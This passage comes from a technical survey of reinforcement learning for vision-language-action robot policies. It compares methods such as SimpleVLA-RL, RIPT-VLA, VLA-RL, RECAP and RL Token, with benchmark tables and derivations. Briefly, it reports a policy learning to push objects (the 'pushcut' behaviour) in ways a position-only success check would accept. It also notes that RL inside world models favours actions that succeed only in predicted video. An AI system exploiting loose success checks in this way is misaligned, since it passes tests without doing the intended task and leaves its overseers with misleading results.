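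|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 7.3% | 25.4% |
| 1,000 | 28.2% | 50.4% |

Broad pre-training did not help the first model, because the model never completed a task and so never earned a reward. A pre-trained language model, by contrast, can usually solve some arithmetic problems before any reinforcement learning.

Li and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning achieves little when the policy's initial success rate is below about 5%. But only one task in this comparison, picking up two bottles, started above zero and within that range. Reinforcement learning raised success on this task from 1.2% to 4.3% when the policy had first been trained on 100 demonstrations, and from 29.7% to 68.3% when it had been trained on 1,000.

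In *Interactive Post-Training for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Tan, Dou and colleagues (2025) reached much higher success rates from equally poor starting points. They trained QueST, a model with only 20 million parameters, on 50 demonstrations of a task in one scene, and then on a single demonstration of the same task in a different scene. Imitation alone succeeded about 5% of the time in the new scene. In the best case, reinforcement learning raised success from 3.5% to 97.2%. In another test the scene stayed the same but the goal changed, for example from putting a mug on the right plate to putting it on the left one. With three demonstrations of the new goal, reinforcement learning raised the average success rate from 0.7% to 59.7%.

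QueST had already learned the necessary movements and only had to use them in a new scene or for a new goal, which may explain why a few lucky successes were enough. A policy can have a low success rate because it lacks a skill or because it rarely selects the right one, and reinforcement learning can probably fix the second problem much more easily.

### Results on LIBERO

Tan and colleagues' RIPT-VLA uses PPO's clipped objective without a value function. *VLA-RL* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) also uses PPO, but with a value function and a second, learned source of reward. The three systems start from different policies, so their final scores can't be used to rank the algorithms.

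| System | Starting policy | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleVLA-RL | OpenVLA-OFT with action tokens, 50 demonstrations per task | 91.0% | 99.1% |
| SimpleVLA-RL | the same, 1 demonstration per task | 48.9% | 96.9% |
| RIPT-VLA | official OpenVLA-OFT | 96.7% | 97.5% |
| RIPT-VLA | QueST | 82.7% | 93.6% |
| VLA-RL | OpenVLA | 76.5% | 81.0% |

Li and colleagues use their own version of OpenVLA-OFT that outputs action tokens, because tokens have the probabilities that GRPO needs. This version starts at 91.0%, while the official one reached 97.1% by imitation alone in its developers' tests, so part of the 8-point gain makes up for a weaker start. Tan and colleagues started from the official version and gained 0.8 points, which could be due to chance with 2,000 attempts per model.

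The result with one demonstration per task is more impressive. After reinforcement learning, the model that started from one demonstration per task did better than the model that had imitated 50. Its success rate on LIBERO's long tasks rose from 17.3% to 91.7%. Needing fewer demonstrations saves a lot of human effort if somebody has already built a simulator of the task with a reliable success check.

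Li and colleagues also made the policy explore more. They raised the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.6, so that the policy chose unlikely actions more often, and let an action's probability rise by up to 28% per batch instead of 20%. These two changes and discarding uniform groups each added roughly 10 to 15 points on the long tasks. They also dropped the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy. On 12 RoboTwin 2.0 tasks, the full method raised success from 38.3% to 68.8%. π0, which was trained only by imitation, scored 52.7% on the same tasks.

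RIPT-VLA compares each rollout's reward with the mean reward of the others in its group. With 2 successes out of 8, the difference is +0.86 for each success and −0.29 for each failure. Like SimpleVLA-RL, it discards groups whose rollouts all succeed or all fail, which raised QueST's average success rate across six sets of tasks from 90.2% to 93.5%.

The official OpenVLA-OFT outputs a single value for each number in an action, with no probability. Tan and colleagues added a small component that predicts how far the action might reasonably vary from this value. The value and the predicted spread define a Laplace distribution, a sharply peaked curve that corresponds to the model's L1 loss. The policy samples actions from this distribution during reinforcement learning and uses the central value in tests.

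Group comparisons assume that all attempts start from the same position, which is easy to arrange in a simulator but difficult on a real table. When Tan and colleagues randomly shifted the objects by about 2.5 cm between attempts, the results hardly changed. Even with shifts of 17.5 cm, the policy did better than one trained by imitation alone.

VLA-RL gives the policy feedback before the end of an attempt. Lu and colleagues cut successful recordings wherever the gripper opened or closed, then marked the moments when the hand almost stopped, assuming that the robot had just finished part of the task. They trained a VLM to reward actions leading to such moments and added its score to the simulator's reward, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. On the spatial tasks, the success rate was 90.2% with the VLM's score and 85.8% without it.

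A value function's early predictions are poor, so Lu and colleagues first train it alone for a few rounds. When they skipped this step, success on the spatial tasks fell to 80.0%, below the 84.7% that the policy had before reinforcement learning. In their results, VLA-RL averages 81.0%, against 85.5% for the version of π0 that outputs FAST tokens, although they write that VLA-RL matches it. The two are close only on the long tasks.

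### Movements that nobody demonstrated

In one RoboTwin task, the robot has to move a can next to a pot. In every demonstration, the robot grasps the can, carries it over and puts it down. After reinforcement learning, the policy pushed the can across the table instead. It also learned to push when the task was to place one object beside another. Li and colleagues call this behaviour "pushcut".

An imitation loss would have penalised the push for differing from the demonstrations. The reward depended only on whether the task was complete, so it was the same for pushing and carrying. Pushing is quicker and may be acceptable for a can. It would be a poor way to move a full glass, but a check based only on the glass's final position would count it as a success.

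Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *VLA Model Post-Training via Action-Chunked PPO and Self Behavior Cloning*, also found that practice led to more direct movements. They combined PPO with imitation of the policy's own best attempts, keeping only successes that took no longer than the longest original demonstration. On ten simulated tasks, the fastest tenth of successful attempts averaged 42 steps, compared with 67 for a policy that had only imitated the same ten demonstrations per task. To open a window, the imitation policy raised the arm and then lowered it towards the handle, while the policy trained with PPO moved the arm straight there.

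The average success rate rose from 70% to 93%. Ordinary PPO without added demonstrations averaged 24% and never succeeded at five of the ten tasks. Imitating its own successes therefore made the policy's learning more stable and let it exceed the original demonstrations.

### Policies without an easy likelihood

PPO and GRPO need the probability of the action that the policy took, which flow-matching models such as π0 do not compute. Developers could in principle calculate it by tracking how much each flow-matching step expands or contracts the space around the action chunk, but a chunk for π0's two-armed robot has 700 numbers, so repeating this throughout training would be very slow.

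One solution is to add a little random noise at every step. Without it, each step leads to exactly one place. With it, the next position follows a normal distribution around that place, which has a simple formula. If $\sigma_k$ is the amount of noise at step $k$, then the path from the initial noise to the finished chunk has the log-probability

$$\sum_k \log \mathcal{N}\big(A^{\tau_{k+1}};\; A^{\tau_k} + \delta\, v_\theta(A^{\tau_k}, o_t, \tau_k),\; \sigma_k^2\big)$$

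plus a term for the initial noise, which does not depend on the network and cancels out in PPO's ratio. The algorithm can then use the probability of the path in place of the probability of the chunk. The added noise also makes the robot try more varied movements.

ReinFlow works this way, and *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used it to train the action expert of π0.5. πRL applies the same principle to VLAs such as π0 and π0.5. In one variant, the network learns how much noise to add. Another variant replaces the fixed steps with a random process designed to produce the same distribution of actions.

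DSRL leaves the flow or diffusion model unchanged and uses reinforcement learning to choose its starting noise. In the earlier example of a hand passing a box, the starting noise determined whether the hand went left or right. If the left route often fails because a cable is in the way, a small added policy can learn to choose noise that sends the hand right. The method avoids computing the large model's likelihood and cannot damage its weights. However, the robot can only make movements that the model already produces from some starting noise.

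Developers can also avoid policy gradients. Physical Intelligence did so with RECAP, the training method for π\*0.6, and reports that RECAP did better than PPO in its own comparison.

### Keeping old skills

Training on one task can worsen a policy's performance on others. Li and colleagues trained policies on nine tasks from a LIBERO group and tested them on the tenth. As success on the nine tasks rose above 90%, further imitation training often reduced success on the tenth to zero. Reinforcement learning improved success on the held-out task in all nine such tests. On one held-out spatial task, it raised success from 43.3% to 71.8%.

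The starting model had already learned from one demonstration of every task in the group, including the tenth, which Li and colleagues call unseen. The test therefore measures how well the policy retains and extends a skill it already has. It is also weak evidence of how the policy handles changes to the scene, and RIPT-VLA's practice did not help with such changes on LIBERO-Plus.

Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, studied forgetting by training a VLA on one simulated task after another, without access to the earlier tasks. They trained it with GRPO, used LoRA to update only a small set of added parameters, and took no special steps to prevent forgetting. Later training reduced success on earlier tasks by less than 2 percentage points on average in each group of tasks, and sometimes improved it.

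On the LIBERO spatial tasks, success rose from 56.9% to 81.2%. Training on all the tasks together reached 85.8%. Hu and colleagues could close such gaps by training longer on the weakest task. Elastic weight consolidation, a well-known technique for preventing forgetting, reached only 66.1% because it also made new tasks harder to learn.

The good result required reinforcement learning, LoRA and a large pre-trained model together:

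| Training on the spatial tasks | Final success | Average loss on earlier tasks | Success on tasks outside the training sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 81.2% | 0.3 points | 57.1% |
| Supervised training instead of reinforcement learning | 29.9% | 78.7 points | 1.1% |
| All parameters trained, without LoRA | 7.3% | 40.9 points | 0.0% |
| A model with 12 million parameters | 13.1% | 11.4 points | 0.0% |

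The small model's loss looks moderate, but it had little left to forget, having lost most of its original ability along the way.

Hu and colleagues attribute the benefit of reinforcement learning to the source of its data. Supervised training raises the probability of a demonstrated action even if the policy was very unlikely to take it, which can require large changes to the network. A policy gradient only adjusts actions that the policy already tries, so the policy changes gradually. For the same reason, a policy that never succeeds cannot learn anything.

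Each attempt also provides very little information when the only reward is 1 or 0. LoRA added about 100 million trainable parameters in these experiments, and Hu and colleagues consider that number ample for what the policy could learn from 50,000 attempts.

The pattern held for a sequence of 30 tasks and for other models and simulators. But π0's success on a harder benchmark rose only from about 19% to 29.5%, and flow-matching models often needed tighter limits on how much training could change them. The comparison also puts supervised fine-tuning at a greater disadvantage than it has in common practice, where developers can mix old data with the new demonstrations. All these experiments were in simulation, with an automatic check for every task.

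### From the simulator to a real robot

A policy trained in simulation may depend on details that differ in reality, such as the look of a table, the friction of a gripper or the force needed to open a drawer. Li and colleagues trained a policy entirely in simulation and tested it on two real robot arms, with 50 attempts at each of four tasks. Reinforcement learning raised the average success rate on the real arms from 17.5% to 38.5%, which was still far below the scores in the simulator. Success at stacking bowls rose from 38% to 70%, but success at picking up a bottle rose only from 0% to 14%.

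Shi and colleagues keep real demonstrations in the training. For each task, they recorded 20 to 50 on a real robot and used them to generate 1,000 simulated ones. They first trained the policy to imitate both kinds. The policy then practised in the simulator, with an added imitation loss on the real demonstrations:

$$L = L_{\text{RL}} + \beta\, L_{\text{imitation}}(\text{real demonstrations})$$

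The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the real demonstrations keep the policy from relying on the simulator's peculiarities. Shi and colleagues tested the method on four real tabletop tasks.

| Average success on the real robot | OpenVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of real demonstrations | 9.1% | 26.7% |
| Imitation of real and simulated demonstrations | 40.0% | 45.9% |
| The same, followed by reinforcement learning in simulation | 64.0% | 66.1% |

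The largest gain for π0.5 was on opening a drawer, where reinforcement learning raised success from 10% to 65%. On pushing a cube according to an instruction, success reached only 18.3%. On picking and placing an object, success ranged from 68.8% to 81.3% across the three kinds of training, but these differences could be due to chance. Shi and colleagues tested one trained model per condition in two sessions, so the results do not show how much success would vary between training runs.

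However, the policy that had practised in simulation kept more of its ability on the picking task than the others when the object or starting pose was unfamiliar. On the drawer task, it matched or beat imitation policies trained on many more real demonstrations.

The method needed both simulated and real demonstrations. Without simulated demonstrations at the start, the policy still had almost no success in the simulator after more than three million steps of practice, because it rarely earned a reward. Without real demonstrations in either stage, it succeeded in 6.3% of real pick-and-place attempts, compared with 81.3% for the full method. Heavily varying the simulator's textures raised the simulation-only result to just 10.9%. Li and colleagues transferred a policy more successfully without real demonstrations, but they used a different simulator and different tasks.

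Building the simulator also takes work, because for every task someone has to model the objects, match the robot's controls and write the success check. The simulation that Shi and colleagues used handles only rigid objects, so it could not train a robot to fold laundry.

### Practising inside a learned world model

A world model can take over the simulator's job of predicting what happens next. It is typically a video generator that takes the current camera images and a proposed action chunk and produces the images that should follow:

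$$\hat{o}_{t+H} \sim p_\phi(o_{t+H} \mid o_t, A_t)$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the world model's parameters and $H$ for the length of the action chunk. The policy takes the predicted images as input and outputs its next chunk, and the world model then predicts the images that follow. Developers do not have to model the objects by hand, and video can represent a deformable towel as easily as a rigid block.

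But a video model generates only pixels, without the object positions that a simulator provides for checking, for example, that a cup is 3 cm from the centre of a plate. Another model has to classify the generated attempt as a success or failure, so training no longer has the easily computed, reliable reward that made simulators attractive.

The predicted video can also be wrong. A world model trained mainly on successful demonstrations has had few examples of missed grasps, so it may show a cup rising with the gripper even when the fingers missed it. Reinforcement learning makes this worse because it favours any action that earns a reward, including actions that work only in the video. Small errors also build up because each prediction starts from the previous one. Imagined attempts are therefore more reliable when they are short, start from real images and stay close to what the robot has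 done in reality.

*VLAW* (2026) addresses the first of these problems by improving the policy and the world model in turn:

1. The robot attempts the tasks in the real world.
2. The developers train the world model further on these attempts, including the failures.
3. The policy makes many more attempts inside the world model, and a vision-language reward model judges them.
4. The policy learns from the attempts judged successful, and the cycle can start again.

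On a real robot, adding imagined attempts improved the policy more than real attempts did alone. The method still needs real attempts, but the policy can improve more from each one.

In the third step, the policy learns to copy any failure that the reward model accepts as a success, so there is good reason to be strict. The developers tested the reward model on 40 hand-labelled trajectories and found fewer false successes when they required a confidence of at least 0.8 to count an attempt as a success. Forty trajectories is too few to measure the error rate precisely.

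Suppose 20 of 100 imagined attempts show a real success. A lenient judge that accepts 90% of the successes and 20% of the failures passes 18 successes and 16 failures, so almost half the training data is failures. A stricter judge that accepts 70% of the successes and 5% of the failures passes 14 successes and 4 failures. The developers lose four good examples, but they can easily generate more.

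A strict threshold only helps with the judge's errors. If the video shows a firm grasp that would have failed in reality, even a perfect judge will label it a success. Only attempts on the real robot can reveal that mistake.

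## Learning from the robot's own attempts with RECAP

Each attempt at a task takes a real robot minutes, and somebody has to put the objects back afterwards. A practical method therefore has to learn from far fewer attempts than a simulator can supply and keep using old ones. Physical Intelligence published such a method, RECAP (RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies), in November 2025. Amin and colleagues used it to train π\*0.6 to make espresso, fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. This successor to π0.5 has a 4-billion-parameter VLM and an 860-million-parameter action expert.

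### A reward for finishing quickly

After each attempt, a person marks it as a success or a failure. Software turns this mark into a reward $r_t$ for every step $t$ up to the last step $T$:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } t = T \text{ and the attempt succeeded} \\ -C & \text{if } t = T \text{ and the attempt failed} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In a successful attempt, the rewards from any step onwards add up to minus the number of steps left. A failed attempt also incurs a penalty $C$, which is large enough to give every failure a low total. The formula works for any task that a person can mark as done or not done, and it rewards speed as well as success.

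The penalty also determines how much extra time a safer movement is worth. If $C$ were 1,000 steps, raising the chance of success from 90% to 95% would be worth 50 extra steps, or one second at the robot's 50 commands a second. With a smaller penalty, the same improvement would be worth less extra time.

### Predicting the time to success

The value function predicts this total from the camera images and the instruction. It has the same design as the policy but uses a smaller VLM, with 670 million parameters. Because assembling a box takes much longer than folding a T-shirt, Amin and colleagues scale the totals for each task to a range from −1 to 0, based on the task's longest attempts. They divide this range into 201 bins, and the network learns to give each bin a probability, using the same cross-entropy loss that trains a model to output binned actions. The predicted value is the average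 of the bins' values, weighted by their probabilities.

Each recorded moment is one training example for the value function, and the target is the total reward that followed. The value function therefore predicts how well the people and earlier policies in the data would do from that moment, not how well the best possible policy would do. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that a Q-function, which predicts the total reward for each possible action, could in principle be more accurate. They chose the simpler method because it was reliable.

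The advantage of an action compares the progress over the next $N$ steps with the time they took:

$$\text{adv}_t = \sum_{k=t}^{t+N-1} r_k + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

Suppose the value is −60, which means the value function predicts that the robot needs 60 more steps to finish the task. Ten steps later, the value is −45. The robot took ten steps, but the predicted number remaining fell by 15, so the advantage is −10 − 45 + 60 = +5. If the value had risen only to −58, the advantage would be −10 − 58 + 60 = −8, because the robot took ten steps to get two steps closer to finishing. During practice on a task, RECAP calculates the advantage over 50 steps, which is one second.

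RECAP gives each movement its own advantage, unlike GRPO. Amin and colleagues give the example of a portafilter, the handled basket that holds the coffee in an espresso machine. If the robot grips the portafilter at the wrong angle, it struggles to insert it later. With a good value function, the grip gets the negative advantage rather than the insertion. In one laundry recording, the predicted value fell when an arm swung up and crumpled a folded shirt.

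### A label in the model's input

RECAP adds a line of text to the model's input that reads "Advantage: positive" if an action's advantage is above a threshold for the task, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. With a threshold of zero, one of the two actions in the example would get a positive label and the other a negative label. The label comes after the model's subtask text and before the actions, so it affects only how the robot moves.

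The policy then trains on all the data by imitation, including the bad actions. It learns what people and earlier policies did in each situation when the result was better than usual, and what they did when it was worse. When the policy runs on the robot, it is always given the label "positive". It no longer needs the value function, so the robot runs as fast as before.

RECAP uses the same training loss as ordinary imitation, with flow matching for the action expert and FAST token prediction for the VLM. It therefore doesn't require the probability of an action chunk, which PPO and GRPO use and which is hard to compute with flow matching.

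The threshold controls how selective the label is. In the first version of their paper, Amin and colleagues say they usually set it so that about 40% of the data from the robot's attempts counts as positive. For T-shirts and shorts, where the policy was already successful but slow, they labelled only the best 10% as positive.

Operators sometimes take over during an attempt, as in human-gated DAgger. RECAP labels all their corrections positive, whatever the value function predicts. Amin and colleagues assume that an expert who steps in acts well, and they want the policy to copy the recovery. Labels based on the computed advantage could mark a good correction as negative, for example if the operator regrasps a cup slowly and carefully. The robot's own actions before the takeover keep their computed labels, so the policy does not have to copy the mistake.

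Corrections also have limits, because operators do not always choose the best movement and taking over disrupts the motion. Amin and colleagues use corrections mainly to fix large mistakes and rely on the robot's own attempts for improvements in speed and fine detail.

### Why the positive label improves the policy

Let $\pi_{\text{old}}$ be the mixture of people and earlier policies that produced the data, and let $I$ mean that an action has the positive label. By Bayes' rule,

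$$\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid I, o) = \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid o)\,\frac{p(I \mid a, o)}{p(I \mid o)}$$

The left side is what the policy learns to do when its input contains the positive label. An action becomes more likely if it gets the label more often than the average action in the same situation, and less likely if it gets the label less often.

Suppose a robot can pick up a cup by the handle or by the rim. In the data it chooses the handle 40% of the time, with an advantage of +6, and the rim 60% of the time, with an advantage of −4. The average is zero, as it must be, because the value function already predicts the average outcome. The benefit of the label depends on how well the value function tells the two grips apart:

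| Value function | Handle grips labelled positive | Rim grips labelled positive | New policy chooses the handle | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 100% | 0% | 100% | +6.0 |
| Noisy | 80% | 30% | 64% | +2.4 |
| Uninformative | 50% | 50% | 40% | 0 |

A higher average advantage in each situation also makes the whole attempt better. With $N = 1$, the advantage is $r_t + V(o_{t+1}) - V(o_t)$. Adding these up over an attempt cancels every value except the first, which leaves the total reward minus the value at the start. Averaged over attempts by the new policy, this gives

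$$\bar{R}(\text{new}) - \bar{R}(\text{old}) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\Big[\sum_t \text{adv}_t\Big]$$

If the new policy's average advantage is at least zero in every situation, it is at least as good as the old one. Keeping only the actions above a threshold cannot lower the average advantage, so the policy with the positive label meets this condition.

The proof assumes exact advantages, whereas RECAP uses a neural network's estimates over 50 steps. In some situations the data may contain no positive action, and then the network has to generalise from other situations. The noisy case in the table suggests that the method can tolerate many wrong labels, but if the labels are unrelated to quality, the policy does not improve.

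The effect of the label can also be strengthened after training. RECAP leaves the label out of 30% of the training examples, so the same network learns the policy both with and without it. The robot can then follow

$$\hat{\pi}(a \mid o) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid o)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid I, o)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid o)}\right)^{\beta}$$

where $\beta = 1$ gives the ordinary policy with the positive label. In the noisy case above, $\beta = 2$ would raise the share of handle grips from 64% to 83%. Image generators use the same technique, called classifier-free guidance, to follow a caption more closely. Amin and colleagues found that high values of $\beta$ can make the robot move too aggressively, so they rely mainly on the threshold and use values between 1.5 and 2.5 where guidance helps.

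*Advantage-weighted regression* (AWR), an older method, uses the advantage as a weight instead. It multiplies the imitation loss for each action by $\exp(\text{adv}_t / \lambda)$, where $\lambda$ sets how strongly the advantage affects the weight. With $\lambda = 5$, an action with an advantage of +5 gets a weight of 2.7, and one with −8 gets 0.2. The bad action hardly affects training, which Amin and colleagues consider a waste of data. RECAP gives it full weight, as an example of what to do when the label is negative.

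*Learning to Fold* (2026), which describes a prizewinning entry in a clothes-folding competition, combines AWR's weighting with RECAP's labels to concentrate the policy more strongly on good actions.

### One round of practice

Before any practice, Amin and colleagues train the value function and then the policy on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots. The policy already sees the labels at this stage, with about 30% of the data marked positive. For each new task, they fine-tune it on demonstrations that all have the positive label, which gives it enough skill to start practising. Each round then has three steps:

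1. The policy attempts the task, sometimes with an operator ready to take over, and people mark the outcomes.
2. The developers fine-tune the value function on all the data collected for the task so far.
3. They compute new labels and fine-tune the policy on the same data.

The data accumulates from round to round, but in steps 2 and 3 they start again from the pre-trained networks instead of continuing from the previous round's. They found that restarting helped keep the policy from drifting over several rounds.

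| Task | Time limit | Attempts without help | Attempts with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 200 s | 300 per round | none |
| Diverse laundry | 500 s | 450 | 287 |
| Double espresso | 200 s | 414 | 429 |
| Boxes | 600 s | 600 per round | 360 per round |

The 960 attempts in a round of box assembly could take up to 160 hours of robot time, not counting resetting the scene. Fine-tuning takes about 200 hours on an H100, a data-centre graphics processor, but ranges from 20 to 520 hours depending on the task. This is a modest amount of computing, so for most developers the robots and the people working with them probably cost more.

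### Laundry, espresso and boxes

Amin and colleagues report the success rate and the throughput, the number of successes per hour. Throughput can double even if the success rate stays the same, provided each attempt takes half as long. People judged each attempt on several criteria, such as the quality of a fold or damage to a box, and the researchers combined these judgments into a single verdict. For the diverse laundry task, the policy trained on 11 kinds of item, but the measurements cover only button-up shirts, one of the hardest kinds.

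The table compares the final policies with π\*0.6 after fine-tuning on demonstrations, before it practised.

| Task | Change in throughput | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | rose by 50% over two rounds | over 90% after the first round |
| Diverse laundry | more than doubled | failures fell by about half, but success stayed below 90% |
| Double espresso | more than doubled | failures fell by about half, to under 10% |
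| Boxes | fell in the first round, then doubled in the second | about 90% for folding and for labelling |

These are large improvements on long tasks with cloth, liquids and cardboard, materials that most simulators handle badly. The box results show that one round may not be enough. In most of the remaining box failures, the robot ran out of time.

It is less clear how much espresso making improved. In the company's announcement, Amin and colleagues write that its success rate more than doubled. If the rate ended above 90%, it must have started below 50%, and failures would have fallen at least fivefold rather than by half.

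The final policies also ran for long periods without interruption, though these demonstrations are better evidence of endurance than of a particular success rate. One policy made espresso drinks for 13 hours, another folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home over more than two hours, and a third assembled 59 boxes for chocolates in a factory.

### The comparison with AWR and PPO

Amin and colleagues also trained policies with AWR and PPO on the data they had collected for T-shirts and shorts. RECAP had by far the highest throughput. AWR reached a reasonable success rate, but its policy was much slower. PPO was stable only when the researchers allowed very small changes to the policy, and then the policy improved little. Neither method did much better than fine-tuning on demonstrations.

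The comparison put PPO at a disadvantage because it normally collects fresh attempts after a few updates, but here it had to learn from a fixed collection, much of it from other policies. These conditions match the practical situation on a real robot, but the result does not show that RECAP would beat PPO in a simulator. AWR and PPO also started from π0.6, which had not learned from advantages during pre-training, so part of RECAP's lead could come from its better starting point. However, Amin and colleagues point out that AWR and PPO benefited from data that RECAP's improved policies had collected.

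Labelling may not be the best choice for every model. *What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining* (2026) compared labelling data by quality, weighting it and filtering out the worst. With π0.5, labelling and weighting gave similar results and both beat filtering. Labelling worked best with SmolVLA, but filtering or weighting worked better with X-VLA. These tests covered pre-training rather than practice on a robot, but they are a reason not to generalise from one model and one laundry task.

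In another comparison on T-shirts and shorts, the policy did worse when trained without the robot's autonomous attempts, so these attempts added something that demonstrations and corrections did not. Amin and colleagues report that the balance between corrections and autonomous attempts varies by task, and that using both generally works best.

### Removing one mistake

Amin and colleagues also tested whether practice could remove a specific fault. They laid an orange T-shirt flat on the table in a position from which the earlier policy often folded it incorrectly. An attempt succeeded only if the shirt was folded correctly within 200 seconds, with the collar centred and facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, the policy succeeded 97% of the time.

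According to the paper, the policy learned this entirely from autonomous attempts, but an appendix to the first version lists 658 attempts with corrections for this test, alongside about 1,000 without. It is therefore uncertain whether the robot's own practice was enough to remove the fault. The test also used a single shirt in a fixed starting position, so the 97% success rate applies to correcting one known mistake, not to folding T-shirts in general.

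### People, exploration and specialists

RECAP still depends on people to mark the outcomes, reset the scene and step in when the robot gets stuck, whereas a language model can practise arithmetic without any of this help. A robot could practise overnight without supervision only if it had a reliable automatic way to judge outcomes and could reset the scene itself.

The method also does little exploration. The policy tries new movements only through the randomness of its own actions or when operators show it something different. *Learning to Fold* explains that methods of this kind shift the policy towards good actions it already produces. If no attempt uses a faster way to turn a sleeve, the method has no example of it to label as positive. This matters less when the demonstrations already contain most of the necessary skills.

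Each final policy is a specialist in one task, so it loses much of the flexibility that makes VLAs attractive. This may be avoidable, since *SOP* (2026) used RECAP to train one policy on several tasks at once. That policy succeeded as often as a specialist at restocking a freezer (75%) and slightly less often at restocking an open cooler (80% versus the specialist's 86%).

Amin and colleagues tested each policy in the same setting where it had practised, so the results give little evidence of how an espresso policy would do with a different machine or in a different kitchen. Physical Intelligence also collected the data, marked the outcomes and ran the comparisons itself.

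The researchers describe the threshold and the number of bins as practical choices that may not be the best ones. *ValueFormer* (2026) changes two other parts of the design. It keeps the size of the advantage, which a positive label discards by marking a slightly better movement and a far better one the same way. It also measures progress by stage instead of by steps, since counting steps can give two robots at the same stage of a task different values just because one works more slowly.

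### Attempts to reproduce the results

Outside researchers have had to build their own versions of RECAP. *RePO-VLA* (2026) reports that no official code or trained model was available when the paper was submitted, so the researchers adapted an open-source version from the RLinf project. They compared the two methods only when training on a fixed dataset, without repeated practice, and say their results do not show that either is better overall.

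Other groups have borrowed parts of RECAP. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) trains a humanoid for shop work using RECAP's text labels and its practice of always labelling human corrections as positive. *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026) trains its value function on both successful and failed attempts, but trains the policy only on successful ones and never uses the negative label. Both papers show that other developers find the approach useful, but they do not test Physical Intelligence's results.

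The most favourable independent test comes from *SimPT*, by Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026). They fine-tuned π0.5 on seven simulated two-armed tasks, with 50 demonstrations for each. When an attempt failed, a motion-planning program, instead of a human operator, took over from an earlier point and completed the task. They then trained several methods on the same data and tested each 1,400 times.

| Method | Success rate |
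|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 67.3% |
| RECAP | 76.5% |
| RECAP with improved value predictions | 79.4% |
| Imitating the corrections | 82.1% |

RECAP clearly improved the policy, but imitating the corrections worked better. In this test the corrections came from a program with access to the exact position of every object, so they may have been more useful than a person's. RECAP was also more sensitive to the data. When the program started its corrections from points saved at fixed intervals, instead of from completed stages of the task, RECAP reached only 66.6%, slightly below the starting policy, while imitating the corrections still reached 80.2%.

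Wang and colleagues think the value function was the weak point. With limited data, it can memorise how each recording ends and stop basing its predictions on what the robot is doing. In one recording, the predicted value rose before the gripper closed on the object. They therefore split the data into five parts and predicted the values for each part with a network trained on the other four. They also smoothed out rapid fluctuations in the predictions.

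When a real robot had to plug in a network cable, this version succeeded in 24 of 25 scenarios and standard RECAP in 18. It solved every scenario the standard version solved and six more, which would be unlikely if the two were equally good. Wang and colleagues do not compare either version with the policy before practice, so the test does not measure how much RECAP itself helped.

Kripner and Straka (2026), in *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data*, found no benefit. They fine-tuned π0.5 to move a chess king between two named squares with a cheap robot arm in a simulator. Their starting policy, trained on 1,000 demonstrations, succeeded about a third of the time. They recorded 1,000 of its attempts, added them to the demonstrations and trained new policies in several ways, with 1,000 test trials for each.

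| Training data and method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 29.9% |
| Demonstrations and successful attempts | 32.9% |
| RECAP labels from a value function | 30.0% |
| The same, with each half of the data labelled by a network trained on the other half | 31.3% |
| Positive labels for successes, negative for failures | 29.8% |

These differences could all be due to chance. However, the policy had learned something from the labels. Its last version succeeded 30% of the time with the positive label, 26% without a label and 24% with the negative one. This suggests that adding the policy's own failed attempts made it worse on average, and that the positive label only offset this decline.

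Their first value function, about as large as the policy's VLM, memorised the training recordings and did no better than chance on new ones. A smaller one, trained for one pass over the data, could often distinguish successful attempts from failed ones after four seconds, before the robot had grasped the king. But the policy did not improve with this one either, so a poor value function can't fully explain the lack of improvement.

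A stricter threshold might have helped the chess policy, although labelling only the successful attempts as positive did not. Kripner and Straka set the threshold at the 30th percentile of the advantages, so 48% of the moments in failed attempts still got a positive label. Amin and colleagues used a stricter threshold during practice, and *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), which adapts RECAP as a baseline in a study of 96 robots, sets it at the 70th percentile.

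Kripner and Straka also left out the human corrections and the advantage labels in pre-training. When a program supplied corrections instead, RECAP scored 35% against plain imitation's 30% on one set of test moves, but 46% against 50% on another.

The independent results do not contradict Physical Intelligence's, because neither group started from a policy already trained on tens of thousands of hours of labelled data. Both groups also measured success rather than throughput, whereas Amin and colleagues' clearest improvement on T-shirts and shorts was in speed.

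## Fast online learning, robot fleets and general models

RECAP collects hundreds of attempts each time before it retrains the policy, so the robot repeats the same mistakes until then. Some developers shorten this cycle by training a small network alongside the VLA while the robot practises. Others connect many robots to one learner, so that each robot learns from the others' attempts. A general model can also learn from attempts labelled good or bad during its main training, which might make practice on each task unnecessary.

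### RL Token: a small learner beside a frozen model

Updating a VLA's billions of parameters takes a lot of computation and many attempts. *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) therefore leaves the VLA unchanged during practice and trains two small networks instead. The *actor* chooses the robot's movements, and the *critic* predicts the reward each movement will lead to.

Both networks need a compact description of the scene. For each task, the researchers first fine-tune π0.6 on 1 to 10 hours of demonstrations. They also train a small transformer to compress the VLA's internal features into a single list of numbers, the RL token. A second transformer tries to reconstruct the features from this list, and training reduces its error:

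$$L_{\text{token}} = \sum_i \lVert \hat{z}_i - z_i \rVert^2$$

Here $z_i$ is the VLA's feature for input token $i$ and $\hat{z}_i$ is the reconstruction. The error can be small only if the RL token retains most of the information in the features. The researchers then freeze the VLA and the compressor.

During practice, the VLA proposes an action chunk $\tilde{A}$. The actor receives this proposal together with $x$, which stands for the RL token and the position of the robot's joints or hand (depending on the task), and outputs its own chunk $A$ of 10 actions, or 0.2 seconds of movement. Its loss is

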